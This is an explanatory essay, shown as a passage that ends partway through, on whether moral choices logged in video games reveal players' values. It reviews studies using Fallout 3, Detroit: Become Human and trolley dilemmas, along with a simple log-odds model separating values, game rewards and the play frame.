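# Do moral choices made in games reveal what players actually value?

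## What it would take for a game choice to reveal a value

Video games have offered moral choices since at least the mid-1980s, when the role-playing game *Ultima IV* appeared. A player may decide whether to rob a shopkeeper, keep a promise or let an enemy live, and many games automatically log these decisions as telemetry. Virtual reality experiments and websites that pose moral dilemmas produce similar records. Some researchers hope to use these millions of choices to learn what people value, whether for psychology or to train AI systems. But the logs don't include the reasons for the choices.

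*Players' Moral Decisions in Virtual Worlds* (Melzer and Holl, 2020) gives the example of Alex, who is playing the post-apocalyptic shooter *Metro Exodus* as the character Artyom. She has looted and killed her way through the game without remorse. Then a member of a rival gang drops his weapon, raises his hands and begs for mercy, and Alex can shoot him or spare him.

Suppose Alex spares the prisoner. She may think it wrong to kill a man who has surrendered. Or she may want an in-game reward, meaning anything the game gives for a choice, such as points, items, new scenes or achievements. Melzer and Holl, for example, imagine rules under which a kill earns 50 points and mercy raises the character's honor level. She may be playing Artyom as a merciful man because that makes a better story, or she may be curious about what the prisoner will say if he lives. She may also have meant to shoot and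 pressed the wrong button. Shooting him would be just as ambiguous, since players also do immoral things for fun, for strategic advantage, or to try out what would be taboo in real life. Even if her motive was moral, the log doesn't show which moral concern moved her. She might feel compassion for the man or think it unfair to attack someone unarmed.

### A simple model of the choice

A short formula helps to keep these explanations apart:

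ln[P / (1 − P)] = V + R + F

- **P** is the probability that the player picks the kind option, here sparing the prisoner. P / (1 − P) is the odds of that option, and ln is the natural logarithm, so the left side is the "log-odds". Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, +1 means about 73%, and −1 about 27%.
- **V** is the value term: the pull toward the kind option that comes from what the player cares about outside the game as well.
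- **R** is the in-game reward term: the pull from the difference in what the game pays for the two options, scaled by how much this player wants it. It is negative when the game pays more for cruelty.
- **F** is the play-frame term. The play frame is the shared understanding that an act is part of a game and does not count as it would outside. F covers whatever that understanding adds or takes away, including the wish to act out a role or break a taboo safely.

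The formula gives a probability because it allows for random error. The player picks the kind option whenever V + R + F + e is above zero, where e is a random number drawn from a logistic distribution with a mean of zero. Slips and passing moods belong in e. Curiosity belongs in R if the player wants to see a scene that only one option unlocks, and in F if she wants to know what it is like to be wicked.

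Two players with different values of V can spare the prisoner equally often. The first cares a good deal about the prisoner but also wants the points for killing him, so V = 2 and R = −1. The second cares nothing for the prisoner but wants the honor bonus, so V = 0 and R = 1. If F is zero for both, each has log-odds of 1 and spares the man 73% of the time. More data of the same kind will not distinguish them, because repetition averages out e but does not change R or F. A version of the scene with no points and no honor bonus would distinguish them, because the first player would spare the man 88% of the time and the second 50%. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that estimate from behavior the goals that would best explain it, has the same ambiguity.

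It is unclear whether people add up considerations in this way. *Moral Dilemmas*, a review of the psychology by Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, describes a similar model by Gürçay and Baron, in which people weigh the alternatives until one gathers enough support, and the support depends on the weights they attach to different values. The review also describes a rival view from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that moral duties have no fixed weights and that a person has to judge in each situation which duty matters more. If ordinary people choose as Ross thought, Alex's V in a ruined city full of mutants may differ from her V at a roadside accident, even if a researcher has measured R and F perfectly. The play frame might also shrink V instead of adding to it, if a player cares about a virtual prisoner only a tenth as much as about a real one. The formula is best used to keep track of which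 explanations a given study has ruled out.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Someone who says that a game choice reveals a value could mean any of three things:

1. The choice matches the morals the player states.
2. The choice predicts what the player does when it matters.
3. The choice shows what the player would endorse on reflection.

A person's stated morals, behavior outside games, and endorsed values can differ, so a game choice may match one but not another. A man may tell a survey that lying is wrong and refuse to lie in a game, yet lie at work every week. His game choice matches his stated morals but doesn't predict his behavior at work. Another man may take revenge both in games and in life, and wish he did neither. His game choices predict his behavior well but are a poor guide to what he endorses.

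To show that game choices match players' stated morals, a researcher needs to measure those morals separately in the same players, preferably before they play. The usual instrument is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a survey that scores how much a person cares about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It is based on a theory by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, who hold that people everywhere share a small set of moral intuitions, which each culture emphasizes differently. As Melzer and Holl summarize it, harm concerns suffering and compassion, fairness concerns justice and honesty, and loyalty concerns threats to a group. Authority concerns respect for rank, and purity concerns disgust at things like contamination. Separate scores are useful because a game scene usually involves only one or two of these concerns. A player's purity score has little to do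 with whether she shoots a prisoner, so a researcher should look for a match with her harm or fairness score. Even a good match shows only that two expressions of a player's morals agree, and she may not have had to give up anything for either.

A harder test is predictive validity, which is how well a measure taken in one setting forecasts behavior in another. Establishing it means following the same players from the game to a consequential choice, one they believe will really affect a person, an animal or money. Choices in single-player games are normally hypothetical, meaning the player knows they will affect nobody. Most dilemma research has also used hypothetical choices, and Demaree-Cotton and Kahane caution that judging an imagined dilemma is rather different from facing one. A few experiments have compared hypothetical answers with choices that had real consequences. A convincing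 test would also show that game choices forecast conduct better than simpler measures do, such as the player's age or a five-minute survey.

Researchers usually report both kinds of evidence as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1. Small values are easy to overrate. Suppose that half of 100 players score high on concern about harm, half score low, and 50 of the 100 spare the prisoner. If r = 0.2, then 30 of the 50 high scorers (60%) and 20 of the 50 low scorers (40%) spare him. With two evenly split yes/no measures like these, r is the gap between the two rates. *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (Rosenthal, 1982) introduced this way of showing a correlation, in which an r of 0.32 becomes 66% against 34%. A gap of 60% to 40% can matter a great deal for a statement about thousands of players, but it is nearly useless for a statement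 about Alex, because someone who guessed her concern about harm from her choice would be right 60 times in 100 instead of 50.

A scene is a poor way to tell players apart when nearly all of them make the same choice. In *Mass Effect*, players decide whether to kill or spare an alien queen who begs for her life, and Melzer and Holl report that a vast majority spare her, although they have just killed dozens of her people. If 90 players in 100 spare her, the correlation between that choice and an evenly split survey measure cannot rise above 0.33, even if all ten who kill her have low harm scores.

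Telemetry does not show whether a player endorses her choice on reflection. She would have to look back at the choice, hear the objections to it, and say whether she stands by it. *Norm conflicts and morality* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, 2026) shows one way to do this, using written dilemmas instead of a game. Participants first judged cases in which harming one person would benefit others. They then read the answers of two fictional participants who had taken opposite sides and criticized each other, and decided whether each criticism was compelling and whose work deserved approval. The researchers used these verdicts to sort 787 people into four groups. Only one group, about 10% of the sample, took the position that it is worse to use a person's death as the means of saving others than to cause the death as a foreseen side effect. Yet that difference affected the case judgments of all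 four groups. Part of the effect may have another cause, because the means version stated that the victim "will die" and the side-effect version only that this was highly likely. Still, the result fits the argument in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) that people often cannot see which factors drive their judgments, and that their verdicts on cases need not follow the principles they accept on reflection. Inferring a person's values from her choices may therefore give a different answer than asking for her principles.

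### What sacrificial dilemmas measure

Much of the data on moral choice, both from laboratories and online, comes from trolley problems. In the trolley case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large person off a bridge into its path. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley case in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later added the footbridge. Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, writes in his debate with Conway in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* that Foot found it obvious that one should turn the trolley, while Thomson and most other people think it clearly wrong to push the person. Foot and Thomson wanted to find a principle that explains this difference, not to survey opinion.

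Psychologists adopted these cases and call them sacrificial dilemmas, in which a person must either let several people be harmed or harm fewer to prevent it. Harming the few to spare the many is called the utilitarian choice, after the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good for everyone. Refusing to harm the few, even though more people then suffer, is called the deontological choice, after theories in which duties and rights limit what anyone may do for a good result. These names describe only the options, so a person can make the utilitarian choice without any utilitarian reasoning.

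Kahane and his co-workers have argued this point most forcefully. In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) gave American volunteers dilemmas like the footbridge along with other questionnaires. Among 194 people, those who made more utilitarian choices scored higher on psychopathic traits (r = 0.29) and were more lenient about offenses like padding an expense account (r = 0.25). In a second sample of 283, the correlation with psychopathic traits was 0.22. Those who made more utilitarian choices also said they would give slightly less of an imaginary $100 bonus to a charity for people in poor countries (r = −0.12), and the researchers found no sign that they identified more strongly with humanity as a whole, as utilitarians would be expected to. These correlations are weak and the donation was hypothetical,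 but a general concern for the greater good should have made the correlation with donations positive. Kahane (2015) also notes in *Sidetracked by trolleys* that people choose differently when the sacrifice benefits themselves, and when it involves foreigners instead of compatriots or strangers instead of family, none of which would matter to an impartial chooser.

Critics argue that sacrificial dilemmas measure only one narrow part of morality. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* distinguishes "instrumental harm", the willingness to hurt some people to benefit more, from "impartial beneficence", the willingness to give strangers' welfare the same weight as one's own. The two tend to occur together in moral philosophers but are independent in everyone else. Kahane adds that most dilemmas look nothing like trolley cases. Someone might have to decide whether to keep a promise that will hurt a third party,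 or whether to take a luxury cruise when the money could save lives. He cites an analysis of 100,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and says that few are even remotely similar to trolley cases.

Paul Conway, the psychologist on the other side of the debate, agrees that the answers do not show whether ordinary people are utilitarians. But he defends the dilemmas as a tool for studying how people decide, and he thinks their structure is common in real life, as when a judge imprisons an offender to protect others or a hospital runs out of staff. His reply to the psychopathy finding uses a method called process dissociation, which presents each dilemma in two versions. In one, the harm does more good than bad, and in the other it achieves too little to be justified. A person's utilitarian score U is how often she rejects the poorly justified harm minus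 how often she rejects the beneficial harm. Her deontological score D is how often she rejects the beneficial harm, divided by 1 − U.

Invented figures show why this matters. Ann rejects poorly justified harm 90% of the time and beneficial harm 40% of the time, so U = 0.5 and D = 0.8. Ben rejects them 40% and 20% of the time, so U = 0.2 and D = 0.25. In the standard dilemma, Ben makes the utilitarian choice more often than Ann (80% against 60%) because he minds harming people less, even though he is less sensitive to whether the sacrifice does any good. Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, found this pattern in real data, where antisocial traits went with weaker deontological tendencies and not with stronger utilitarian ones. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since Conway's group calls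 a judgment utilitarian if it favors the greater good, whatever the motive. Conway et al. (2024), in *Is it fair to kill one to save five*, also say that these scores describe patterns of response and do not reveal philosophical commitments or psychological mechanisms.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer tested the dispute directly with a related but more elaborate method, and their results fall between the two camps. Among participants who sided with the utilitarian view, psychopathic traits and moral egoism were associated with less sensitivity to consequences, which counts against the idea that callousness drives that sensitivity. But these participants were not unusually altruistic toward distant strangers, and when a trolley case let them sacrifice themselves, they tended to sacrifice the stranger instead. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer conclude that people who accept such harm have a real but limited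 concern for the greater good, which does not extend to making personal sacrifices to help strangers.

In that single trolley case, which had no matched version, the old link between psychopathic traits and sacrificing the stranger reappeared. A game that gives each player one sacrifice dilemma and records the choice collects the same kind of data. To learn whether a player was weighing lives or was merely untroubled by killing, its designers would have to add a second scene in which the same killing achieves almost nothing.

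## How closely players' choices match their stated morals

The most direct way to compare a player's game choices with her morals is to ask about her morals first and then watch her play. Weaver and Lewis (2012), in *Mirrored morality*, gave 75 people the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and then had them play the first act of *Fallout 3*, a post-apocalyptic role-playing game. Medical News Today reported that the volunteers were 18 to 24 years old and played games for an average of 7.5 hours a week. The act follows the player's character from birth through childhood, so players did not take over a hero with a fixed personality. At her tenth birthday party, for example, another child demands her sweetroll, and the player can hand it over, fight him or insult his mother. The researchers recorded the sessions and coded the moral decisions. Flescher (2015), in *I could never do that in real life*,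 a master's thesis on the same question, counts 17 points at which a player could help or harm another character.

Most participants made moral decisions, and their questionnaire scores predicted differences in how they played. Those who behaved antisocially felt guiltier but enjoyed the game no less. In a sample of 75, a correlation has to reach about 0.23 to be statistically significant, which in Rosenthal's display is a split of roughly 60% versus 40% between two groups. Studies of this size therefore miss weaker links and tend to exaggerate those they find, because only the larger estimates reach significance.

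### Do players treat characters as people?

Weaver and Lewis concluded that players interacted with the game's characters as if they were real people. In an interview for Popular Science's *GameSci* (2012), Weaver said that participants told him things like "I felt bad for character x", and that they felt guilt over "a bunch of pixels on a screen". Some participants killed or stole for gain. Weaver said they were playing strategically because they had experience with this game or similar ones, not because they had a warped sense of right and wrong. He thinks people find it hard to override their morality the first time through a game, and that this may change once they know how it works.

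Other research supports part of this view. Flescher describes an experiment by Coulson, Barnett and colleagues in which people played through a story with ten computer-controlled companions and then rated them. Players became attached to some companions, and how much they cared about a companion was unrelated to how useful it was in the game, which suggests they didn't see the characters only as tools. But Flescher also describes a virtual-maze experiment by Kozlov and Johansen in which people were less willing to help a character when many bystanders were present, as happens in real life. This effect appeared only if participants thought real people controlled the bystanders.

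The Conversation's *Videogames and morality* criticizes the *Fallout 3* study in detail. The researchers disguised the purpose of their questionnaire, but the act they studied contains a quiz with plainly moral questions, so players may have guessed that the study was about morality. The game's morality meter, Karma, also tells players whether an action counted as good or bad and affects how friendly other characters are, which gives selfish players a reason to be kind. Others might play a virtuous hero because it suits the story, or give up the sweetroll to see what happens and then reload the game to try something else. Fans of the developer's earlier games might recognize the sweetroll scene as an in-joke. Because the act is also a tutorial, newcomers may have behaved well because they didn't know what else was possible or didn't want to interrupt the instructions.

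Weaver and the critic both think that newcomers tend to follow everyday morals, but Weaver thinks they are playing as themselves, while the critic thinks they may just be playing safe. If Weaver is right, newcomers' choices should match their questionnaire scores more closely than veterans' choices do. If newcomers are only being cautious, nearly all of them should be kind whatever their scores, and the match should be weaker. The link that Weaver and Lewis found between scores and choices counts somewhat against the critic's explanation, since caution alone would not make people with lower scores behave worse. But in a sample that mixes newcomers and veterans, the same link could appear without anyone's morals influencing their choices, if the veterans happened to score lower on care and also played strategically.

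### When a moral concern is salient

Much of this research relies on Tamborini's model of intuitive morality and exemplars. According to the model, some moral concerns are more salient to a person than others, which means they come to mind more easily, rank higher among her concerns and influence her judgment faster. Salience is partly a lasting trait, but a scene can also raise it temporarily. When a game scene involves a salient concern, the player has an immediate gut reaction and usually follows it. She deliberates only if something conflicts, for instance if two concerns point in opposite directions. A player who is deeply bothered by unfairness should therefore refuse to cheat, while one who rarely thinks about fairness will decide on other grounds.

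Joeckel, Bowman and Dogruel (2012) tested this in *Gut or Game?*, using a modified version of a commercial game. They treated each participant's highest-scoring concerns on the questionnaire as salient and the lowest-scoring ones as not salient. According to Melzer and Holl's summary, players were less likely to violate a concern that was salient for them, and made rather random decisions when it was not. In the earlier formula, the value term V is therefore large for salient concerns and close to zero for the rest. When V is close to zero, the choice depends on the in-game rewards and the play frame, and if those are weak too, it is random.

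If this is right, cruel choices reveal more about players' values than kind ones do. Suppose care is salient for half of all players, who harm a character 10% of the time, and the other half choose at random and harm the character 50% of the time. A player who harms the character has an 83% chance of being in the second group. A player who is kind has only a 64% chance of being in the first, because half of the players who choose at random are also kind.

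In *The effect of moral intuitions on decisions in video game play*, Tamborini, Bowman and colleagues (2018) asked whether lasting or momentary concerns influence choices more. According to Tampere University's *Moral Judgements in Play*, 186 participants filled in the questionnaire, completed a short tutorial and then played a series of quests, one for each of the five concerns and one that was morally neutral. After each quest, they took a test of which concerns were on their minds. The lasting concerns predicted choices better than the momentary ones did.

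But scores on fairness and purity did not predict what players chose. People who scored low on fairness still refused to steal from children, and people who scored low on purity still declined to swim in filthy water. The researchers suggested that players may have feared that the game would punish them for stealing or that the water would hurt them. If so, the quests measured the in-game reward term R as well as V, since even a player who feels no disgust has good reason to avoid water that could injure her character. To isolate purity, a designer would need revolting water that players know is harmless.

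Psychology of Games' *Nudging Moral Choices in Games* (2018) adds that researchers have mostly used Tamborini's model to study care, by looking at reactions to violence, and that fairness is the only other concern they have studied much. So there is less evidence on whether game choices reflect players' concern for loyalty, authority or purity.

### A game built for the test

Rewards in commercial games can bias choices, so Hodge, Taylor and McAlaney (2019), in *(A)morally Demanding Game?*, used a game made for research. They recruited 115 undergraduates and analyzed data from 101. After filling in the questionnaire, each student walked through a realistic 3D building with six rooms. In each room, a character presented a situation that involved one moral concern, and the student could uphold or violate that concern. The concerns were the usual five plus liberty, which Haidt's group later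 added to the theory.

On average, the students upheld 5.19 of the six concerns. Their six questionnaire scores together explained about 5% of the variation in how often they did so, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The care score was a significant predictor. With the other scores held equal, students who scored one standard deviation higher on care upheld concerns about a third of a standard deviation more. Gaming habits explained much more of the variation, about 30%. Students who said they usually played evil characters made more violating choices, as did those who had played more genres. But the researchers asked about evil characters after the game, so some students may have based their answer on what they had just done.

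Hodge and colleagues also tested the salience idea. For each concern, they checked whether students who ranked it highest or lowest on the questionnaire chose differently from everyone else, and they found no significant association. They concluded that real-life morality was unrelated to decisions in the game. However, the percentages and test statistics that they published make it possible to work out the counts behind this result:

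| Concern in the scene | Group | Violated it in this group | Violated it among the other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Ranked it highest | 0 of 52 (0%) | 4 of 49 (8%) |
| Fairness | Ranked it highest | 0 of 33 (0%) | 2 of 68 (3%) |
| Liberty | Ranked it highest | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 76 (3%) |
| Authority | Ranked it lowest | 10 of 22 (45%) | 23 of 79 (29%) |
| Loyalty | Ranked it lowest | 10 of 30 (33%) | 21 of 71 (30%) |
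| Purity | Ranked it lowest | 8 of 59 (14%) | 1 of 42 (2%) |

Five of the six comparisons lean in the direction the salience idea predicts, and only liberty goes the other way. None of the four students who violated care had ranked it highest. This is the strongest association possible with four violators, but it still narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). The scenes were too easy to reveal differences between students, so the study cannot distinguish a weak match between morals and choices from no match.

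Of the 49 students who had not ranked care highest, 45 upheld it anyway, which casts doubt on the claim that players choose at random when a concern is not salient. The ranking may partly explain this result, since a student whose second-highest score is care may still value it highly. Psychology of Games points out that someone can score high on all of the concerns, and Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that a person's top score may not differ meaningfully from the next one.

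Imprecise measurement also makes any match look weaker than it is. Psychologists rate how consistently the items of a questionnaire scale agree with each other on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, and in this study the ratings ranged from 0.62 for liberty to 0.84 for purity, with care at 0.69. The expected effect on a correlation is:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the questionnaire × reliability of the game measure)

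If the true correlation between caring about harm and acting on it in games were 0.5, and a handful of game choices had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation would be about 0.29, given the care scale's reliability of 0.69. A true gap of 75% to 25% would appear as about 65% to 35%.

The match may also look stronger than it is because the students filled in the questionnaire and played the game in the same laboratory session. Those who wanted to make a good impression could have done so in both, which would make their answers and choices agree. All the students were undergraduates at one university, with an average age of 20, so the results may not hold for older players or for people who play at home without a researcher nearby.

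Most comparisons of this kind do not measure what players do outside the game, but Hodge and colleagues included one task that did. After playing, the students chose easy or hard puzzles for another participant, who could win a prize by solving enough of them. This participant did not exist, but the students believed their choice would affect a real person. Those who had upheld more concerns in the game tended to be more helpful, but this link also fell just short of significance (p = 0.061).

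### What players say about their reasons

A correlation between moral scores and choices does not show why players made those choices. Krcmar and Cingel (2016), in *Moral foundations theory and moral reasoning in video game play*, asked people to think aloud while playing *Fallout 3*. Melzer and Holl report that 54% of the considerations were moral, such as helping a city because it felt like home, and 46% were strategic, such as helping a character to earn in-game money. A log of players' choices would not distinguish between these two reasons for helping. The split also helps explain why correlations with moral scores are modest, since nearly half of the reasoning was strategic. But thinking aloud may change how people play, because players who have to explain themselves to a researcher may look harder for a respectable reason.

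Another experiment, *Rational versus intuitive processing* (Krcmar and Eden, 2017), used a mission from *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* in which the player accompanies gunmen who massacre civilians. As Melzer and Holl summarize it, people for whom care was highly salient felt guiltier, but care did not predict how many bullets they fired. Players can hold their fire in this mission, but they cannot prevent the killings. The number of bullets fired might not distinguish a horrified player from an indifferent one.

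Flescher recruited 51 people online, partly through Reddit, to fill in the questionnaire and describe decisions they had made in role-playing games. He found a relationship between their scores and how they said they liked to play. Many wrote about staying true to themselves, but others explained that "it's a game" or that they could reset it after a bad choice. Flescher did not observe any play, so both the scores and the accounts of play are self-reports. A person who thinks of herself as kind may score high on care and also remember her kind choices better than her cruel ones.

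Arrambide and colleagues (2022) studied *Detroit: Become Human*, a story-driven game about androids, and concluded in *I Don't Want To Shoot The Android* that players translate their real-life moral intuitions into decisions in the game. In an interview, a player of a game like this can explain motives that a questionnaire score leaves out, such as whether she spared an android out of compassion or because she expected a better ending.

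Interviews and questionnaire scores can disagree because they rest on different theories of morality. *Measuring Morality in Videogames Research* explains that the Moral Foundations Questionnaire is based on a theory that gut feelings drive moral judgment and deliberation plays a much smaller part. The older Moral Judgment Interview relies on people putting their reasoning into words. If the gut-feeling theory is right, some of what players say in interviews is justification they came up with after the choice. If it is wrong, the questionnaire misses much of the thinking that led to the choice. A researcher who finds that players' choices closely match their interviews but only weakly match their questionnaire scores cannot tell from this which to believe.

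### What worldwide totals can show

*Detroit: Become Human* also publishes worldwide statistics on its players' decisions. Holl and Melzer (2021) used them in *Moral Minds in Gaming* to study choices on a larger scale than any laboratory could. They coded whether each decision in the game was morally relevant, which moral concerns it involved and what the circumstances were, then compared these codes with the worldwide figures.

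Researchers classified 73.21% of the game's decisions as morally relevant, most often because they involved harm or authority. This figure describes the game's script, not how often players acted morally. Players leaned toward the moral option overall, and were more likely to choose it under time pressure and when nonhuman characters were involved. *Moral Decision-Making in Video Games* (Holl, 2022) also reports that choices varied with the character being played.

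The scenes being compared differ in more than one way. For example, a designer may add a countdown to rescues, where the kind option is obvious, and leave it out of harder dilemmas. Players would then look kinder under time pressure even if the countdown had no effect. Holl's later laboratory experiment with 101 players found the same effect of time pressure, but it was inconclusive on whether players' empathy predicted their choices.

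In a branching story, the totals for a late scene also come only from players whose earlier choices led there. If cruel players lose a character halfway through, the totals for later scenes with that character will include only the kinder players' choices. Counting replays distorts the totals too. A player who is merciful the first time and ruthless the second, to see the other ending, adds one choice to each side.

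Even perfectly accurate totals would not reveal any single player's values, because they do not show which choices belong to the same person. Suppose that in each of two scenes, 70% of players choose the kind option. The same 70% might be kind both times. Or every player might have an independent 70% chance of being kind in each scene, in which case 49% would be kind both times. The totals show only that between 40% and 70% of players were kind both times.

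With more scenes, the totals are even less informative about individuals. If 70% of players are kind in each of ten scenes, the same 70% might be kind in every scene, in which case players differ sharply in how they treat the characters. Every player might instead be cruel in three scenes, with the scenes varying between players, in which case they are all equally kind overall.

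## How treating an act as play changes the choice

The studies of stated morals leave open whether players would have chosen the same way if the people in front of them were real. The Dutch historian Johan Huizinga described play as taking place inside a "magic circle", which Melzer and Holl explain as a space detached from everyday life, where acts don't have their usual consequences. For example, a poker player who bluffs her friends hasn't wronged them, though the same deception would be fraud if she were selling them a car.

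Treating an act as play can affect a choice like Alex's in several ways. She accepts that she may do whatever the game's rules allow, so shooting the surrendering man is an ordinary move, like taking a pawn in chess. She also knows that he cannot suffer, which removes the main reason for sparing a real prisoner. And the story may give her an excuse, for instance if his gang has just murdered her friends.

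Other moral reasons still apply when the player knows that nobody gets hurt. Coghlan (2025), writing about the ethics of playing alone, emphasizes integrity and self-repugnance, which concern the player's own character rather than the victim. If Alex spares the man because she would dislike herself for shooting him, she is acting on a value that treating the act as play hasn't changed.

### Excuses that a game supplies

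The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people do harm without condemning themselves. In his account, moral standards restrain a person only when something activates them, and she can also disengage them by justifying what she does. He called this moral disengagement and described eight ways of doing it. A violent game can supply all eight:

| Mechanism | How it works | What it might look like in a shooter |
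|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The harm serves a good cause | The mission will save a city |
| Euphemistic labeling | Mild words hide the act | "Neutralize the target" |
| Advantageous comparison | Someone else did worse | The enemy burned a village |
| Displacement of responsibility | An authority ordered it | A commander gives the order |
| Diffusion of responsibility | The whole group did it | The squad fires together |
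| Disregard of consequences | The harm stays out of sight | Bodies vanish after a few seconds |
| Dehumanization | The victims are less than human | All enemies wear the same mask |
| Attribution of blame | The victims brought it on themselves | They shot first |

Klimmt and colleagues added a ninth excuse to Bandura's eight, "it's just a game," which only players can use. Bandura's excuses also work outside games, so a player who shoots because her commander told her to may be showing how she responds to authority in general. A player who shoots because the victims are only pixels could not use that excuse anywhere else, so her choice reveals much less about her.

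None of these excuses works completely. Melzer and Holl describe an experiment by Hartmann, Toz and Brandon in which players of a shooter felt less guilty after justified violence than after unjustified violence, a result that Grizzard and colleagues replicated. If nothing inside the magic circle counted morally, justification would make no difference. Gollwitzer and Melzer found that inexperienced players felt guiltier about unjustified violence than experienced players. People may learn to rely on the play frame as they play more, or those who feel little guilt may be more likely to keep playing violent games.

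Daniel Shafer of Baylor University tested whether players who excused their choices had made crueler ones. He randomly assigned each of 110 students to one of three game scenes. Some played the airport massacre from *Modern Warfare 2* described earlier. Others played a part of *Fallout 3* in which they could defuse an atomic bomb in the middle of a town or detonate it for a larger payment. The rest decided whether to kidnap a baby whose blood could cure a disease among slaves. Afterward, the students wrote two or three sentences about their choice. Shafer dropped 27 who reported technical problems or showed no interest in the research, and sorted the other 83 by whether they had given a moral reason or an excuse.

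Of the 41 students who gave a moral reason, 34 (83%) made the choice that spared innocent people, compared with 15 of the 42 (36%) who gave an excuse. The most common excuse was that it was just a game. Students who made the cruel choice enjoyed playing about as much as the others.

Shafer warns that this does not show that disengagement caused the cruel choices, because the students explained themselves only afterward. Someone who has just blown up a town for money can hardly write that it was right, so the choice may have produced the excuse. He also pooled the three scenes. If the airport mission led more students to shoot and also offered more excuses, such as following the group, cruel choices and excuses would be correlated even if excuses had no effect on anyone's choice.

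The figures show how much a log of players' choices leaves out. Of the 49 students who spared the innocent, 15 (31%) did not give a moral reason. Of the 34 who made the cruel choice, 7 believed they had done the right thing. A player might, for example, kidnap one baby in the hope of curing many slaves.

### Playing a role and playing again

A player can also choose on behalf of a character. If Alex plays Artyom as a hardened killer, she may shoot the prisoner because Artyom would, and her choice mostly reveals what she thinks Artyom is like. Coghlan cites the game scholar Miguel Sicart, who describes a tension in play between being faithful to the game and to one's real-world commitments.

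Some people regularly choose to play villains. In the purpose-made game by Hodge and colleagues, the 18 students who said they usually played evil characters violated about one more moral concern than those who favored good ones, after controlling for other gaming habits. This difference is large, since the average student violated fewer than one. The preference may reflect a darker character, but it may equally be a taste in stories, like a preference for crime novels.

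Replays distort the worldwide totals for *Detroit*, and they can also make players look much crueler than they are. Suppose that 80% of players spare a prisoner the first time, that replays make up 30% of all logged choices, and that only 20% of the choices in replays are merciful. Only 62% of the logged choices would then be merciful (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%), compared with 80% of first choices. If the developer stores an anonymous account number with each choice, researchers can discard everything after a player's first playthrough. This would not filter out a player who has already watched the merciful ending online and shoots the prisoner to see the other one.

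Role-play can also make players look kinder than they are. Consalvo, Busch and Jong (2016), in *Playing a better me*, drew on about two dozen interviews to describe how players "rehearse their ethos" through moral choices. In their account, players bring their morals into the game and keep pushing back against the "magic circle" that is supposed to separate play from ordinary life. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen (2020), in *Narrative video game aesthetics and egocentric ethics*, compares this rehearsal to the way people imagine possible actions before a real decision, an idea he takes from the philosopher John Dewey.

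Rehearsing a moral choice in a game takes little sacrifice, however. A player who gives all her water to a virtual beggar loses a few points, while giving a real beggar a day's wages means giving up what she worked all day to earn. Her game choices would then make her seem more generous than she is in daily life. They might still be good evidence of what she would endorse on reflection, if she is rehearsing to be the person she wants to be. But the interviews cannot show how common this is, since people who volunteer to discuss their moral choices in games probably take those choices more seriously than most players. Consalvo and colleagues also found that a game's length and its system for saving progress can push players into choices that don't fit their beliefs.

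The same person may approach games differently from one evening to the next. In focus groups that Holl describes in her dissertation, frequent gamers said they deliberately chose between light entertainment and more meaningful play, depending on their mood.

### What happens when researchers assign the role

If role-play strongly affects choices, telling people what kind of character they are playing should change what they do. *To Kill or Not to Kill* (Holl, Steffgen and Melzer, 2022) reports a test of this in the laboratory experiment mentioned earlier for its result on time pressure. *Kill or Spare* reports the same experiment. The 101 participants played four chapters of *Detroit: Become Human* for about 55 minutes, with up to 13 moral decisions. Before playing, 39 participants read a description of their character as moral, 42 read one describing the character as immoral, and 20 read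 nothing.

The researchers expected the immoral description to lead to more immoral choices, but it didn't. In a summary of the results, Holl and Melzer report that players chose the moral option 69.9% of the time with the moral description, 69.7% with the immoral one and 67.5% with none. A big effect is unlikely, because the margin of error on the difference between the two descriptions is roughly seven percentage points, given groups of about 40 and a standard deviation of 16 points in individual players' scores.

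Individual players still differed a great deal. Some chose the moral option in 22% of their decisions and others in all of them. Some of this difference is chance, because each person made only 8 to 13 decisions, and players who took different paths through the story faced different scenes. Choices also depended on the scene. A clear majority chose the moral option in eight of the 13 decisions and the immoral option in two, and players showed no clear preference in the other three.

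A written description may be too weak to create a role. Players may have treated it as background rather than an instruction, or forgotten it once the story began. *How decisive are you while playing a video game?* argues that *Detroit* fosters empathy for its oppressed androids and steers players toward predetermined outcomes, which could easily outweigh a description read an hour earlier. So the experiment shows that a role assigned in writing has little effect in this game, but it does not test what happens when a player invents a villain because she wants to play one.

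Time pressure mattered more than the description. Players chose the moral option in 72.1% of decisions with a time limit and 65.5% of those without one. People may react morally at first and take a moment to remember that it's only a game. Similarly, students who decided faster in Hodge and colleagues' game upheld more moral concerns (r = 0.25). But people also decide quickly when a choice is easy, and the timed and untimed decisions again came from different scenes. A better test would show everyone the same scene and give only half of them a countdown.

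### A world about to be erased

Players in these experiments knew that nobody outside the game would suffer, but they could still be punished in the game. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) examines what people do when that threat disappears too. It analyzes 275 million telemetry records from 81,174 players in an 11-week test of *ArcheAge*, an online fantasy game in which many people share one world. At the end of the test, the developer deleted every character and all virtual property.

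*ArcheAge* lets players fight each other, but it penalizes killing a member of one's own character race as murder. In the last days of the test, the penalties no longer mattered. If the penalties alone had kept players peaceful, murders should have risen sharply.

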